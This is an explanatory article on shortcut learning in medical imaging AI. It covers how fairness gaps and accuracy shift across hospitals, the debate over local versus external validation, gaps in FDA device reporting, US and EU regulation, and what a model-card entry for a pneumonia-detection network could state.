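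They looked for shortcuts by comparing error rates between groups of patients. For networks that detected an enlarged heart, for example, the share of missed cases differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. For most of the attributes and tasks they highlighted, networks whose internal descriptions contained more information about an attribute also had larger gaps. This is consistent with the networks using the attribute as a shortcut, although a disease may also be harder to see in some groups.

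Several training methods closed the gaps in error rates in Boston with little loss of AUC. The researchers then tested the networks on five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks with a high AUC in Boston generally had a high one elsewhere too. But in five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in another three, the gaps in Boston and elsewhere were only weakly related.

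One network trained at Stanford wrongly declared sick men and sick women healthy about equally often when tested there. In Boston, this error became 3.9 percentage points more common for women but only 0.8 points more common for men, a gap that a developer who checked for bias only at Stanford would have missed.

Yang and colleagues also compared ways to choose a network when a developer has data from only one site. Networks whose internal representations contained the least information about patients' attributes had smaller gaps between patient groups at other sites than networks chosen for having the smallest gap in Boston.

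Removing an attribute's influence can also do harm when the attribute is a real risk factor, as sex is for breast cancer. In Boston, among networks that judged whether an X-ray was normal, those with more equal error rates across groups also gave probabilities whose reliability differed more between groups.

### External tests or repeated local ones

Researchers disagree about how to deal with such failures. In medicine, many treat an external test, usually called external validation, as the final proof that a model is safe. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that each hospital should instead test a model on its own patients before using it and repeat the test regularly.

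Their first objection is that researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the hospitals that will buy the model. They also point out that many models use information about how a hospital works as well as about the patient's body. They write that if a model for predicting readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible. After criticism of how its widely known sepsis model performed locally, Epic announced that it would adjust the model to each hospital's patients.

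Under their proposal, a hospital first tests the model on past records. It then runs the model in silent mode, recording its predictions without showing them to staff. The hospital compares these predictions with what happened to the patients, adjusts the model if necessary, and keeps checking it after staff begin to use it.

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) agree in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that a good result at one external site proves little, and they also recommend a local test before use. But they want more external tests, because only results from many sites can show how much a model's performance varies.

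Researchers tested one model, which predicted deaths among hospital patients with COVID-19, on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. Its average AUC was 0.77, but at a new site it would likely be between 0.63 and 0.87. The number of deaths there could be anywhere from about a quarter of the number predicted to almost twice that number. A hospital deciding whether to buy the model would learn much more from these ranges than from a single successful test.

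External tests can also help explain a drop in performance. Across 104 models for heart and vascular disease, the median AUC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in external tests, or 0.68 after adjusting for differences between the patients. About a third of the drop therefore arose because the new patients were more alike, which makes them harder to rank. The rest could be due to shortcuts, overfitting or differences in measurement.

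Repeated testing matters most when conditions change over time. EuroSCORE predicts the risk of death after heart surgery. In Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, actual mortality fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6 to 7.6 percent. The AUC showed no steady decline, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the growing overestimate of risk.

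Local testing can miss shortcuts. A hospital that adjusts a model using its own data and then tests it on similar data is running an internal test. The hip-fracture model had an AUC of 0.78 at its own hospital, but performed no better than chance once the researchers balanced the test set. It could have passed a local test there as long as the scanners and the staff's habits stayed the same. Repeated tests would probably detect a failure after the hospital replaced a scanner, but only after the model had made mistakes. An external test might have revealed the shortcut earlier.

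Small hospitals may also have too few cases for a local test. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a test needs at least 100 to 200 patients in the rarer group. Where about 1 percent of X-rays show pneumonia, as in the Indiana data, a test would need at least 10,000 X-rays.

The choice between local and external tests depends on how widely people will use the model. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends local tests followed by a silent trial for a model that one hospital will use, and external tests for a model meant to work elsewhere. A company that sells to many hospitals needs both. However, *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that journals that require an external test of every new model encourage researchers to use small or unrepresentative datasets just to meet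 the requirement.

### What the documents contain

A hospital needs to know where a model was tested to judge whether the results apply to its own patients. A model card can record this. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed these short documents in 2019 to describe a model's intended use, its training and test data, and its performance in different groups. For medical devices in the United States, the main public document is the summary that the FDA releases when it allows a product onto the market.

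*Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the team's 2021 survey of the summaries for 130 AI devices. Only 37 reported tests at more than one site, and eight of those had used just two. To show why testing at several sites matters, the team trained a network to detect collapsed lungs at each of three US hospitals and tested each network at all three. The networks performed substantially worse at hospitals where they had not been trained. Among patients in Boston, the difference in AUC between white and Black patients was 0.024 for the network trained there, but 0.043 and 0.109 for the other two. Wu and colleagues attribute the variation to differences between the patients, although the hospitals' equipment and labels may also have contributed.

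A larger survey followed in Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covered 691 devices.

| Information in the summary | Wu and colleagues (130 devices, 2015–2020) | Lin and colleagues (691 devices, 1995–2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of test sites | 32% | 18% |
| Number of patients or cases tested | 55% | 47% |
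| Performance in different patient groups | 13% | 9% |

The second survey included older devices and may have classified the summaries differently, so its lower figures don't prove that reporting got worse. Some reporting has improved. Lin and colleagues found that 19.3 percent of summaries from 2021 or later compared patient groups, up from 2.5 percent of earlier ones. Neither survey reports how many summaries identified the scanners, so even a summary that is complete on these measures may omit a condition that the model depends on.

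The number of devices has continued to grow. A newer study, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, compared the FDA's list with trial registries and published research, and found that only three of the 1,357 cleared devices had been tested on patient outcomes.

Reports of problems after a device goes on sale may not reveal a shortcut either. Lin and colleagues found 489 adverse event reports involving 36 devices, and 458 of the reports concerned malfunctions. A network that relies on a scanner's signature produces a plausible score without malfunctioning in the usual sense, so someone has to discover that the score is wrong and then work out why.

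### Requirements in the United States and Europe

US rules do little to make companies find or describe such a dependence. Of the 691 devices, 668 reached the market through a procedure called 510(k), in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Lin and colleagues note that the procedure does not require independent clinical evidence for every new device, and that the older product may have had little testing. Yang and colleagues report that the FDA does not require external tests of clinical AI. In January 2025 the agency published draft guidance with an example model card, but FDA guidance is not binding.

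The European Union's AI Act, which the European Parliament passed in March 2024, covers most AI medical devices that need an outside assessment. It requires their training data to suit the setting where people will use them, and their instructions to state any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. As passed, the Act does not apply these requirements to medical devices until August 2027. In 2026 the main European law for these devices is still the Medical Device Regulation, which requires clinical evidence and monitoring after sale but has no rules specifically for training data.

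Developers can foresee a change of scanner even if they have never heard of shortcut learning, but they can't describe a particular shortcut until someone has found it.

### An entry for the pneumonia network

Suppose the developers of the pneumonia network trained at two hospitals had to state the conditions under which its scores hold, after finishing the internal test but before running any of the later experiments. The table shows what a full entry would contain and which parts they could have written at that point.

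| Statement in the entry | Could the developers have written it? |
|---|---|
| The network takes frontal chest X-rays, reduced to 224 by 224 pixels. | Yes |
| The training X-rays came from NIH, where 1.2 percent had a pneumonia label, and Mount Sinai, where 34.2 percent did. | Yes |
| Mount Sinai's labels include cases in which the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. | Yes |
| The AUC of 0.931 applies to a mixture of patients from both hospitals. Within one hospital, it is 0.733 or 0.805. | Only if they scored the hospitals separately |
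| The network partly recognises the hospital, so its score holds only where that clue predicts pneumonia as it did in training. | No; the evidence came from the experiment that varied the pneumonia rates |
| Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department use different portable scanners, and the wards have more pneumonia. | No; the researchers noticed the scanners only after a network told the departments apart |
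| The network recognises the hospital by the following features, and a new scanner would change its scores by the following amount. | No; the study did not establish this either |

The statements that the developers could have written are still valuable. Without access to the network or the images, a reader can use the two pneumonia rates and the number of X-rays from each hospital to calculate that the hospital's name alone gives an AUC of about 0.86. This calculation would be impossible if the entry gave only the combined pneumonia rate.

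Developers can also list the conditions that never varied in their tests, even if they don't know whether these matter. They might note that all the X-rays from one department came from a single manufacturer's scanner, or that nobody had tested the network on outpatients. For a product built on a foundation model, they could name that model and give a measure of its hospital signature, such as a PathoROB score. A hospital with a different scanner would then know what to test first.
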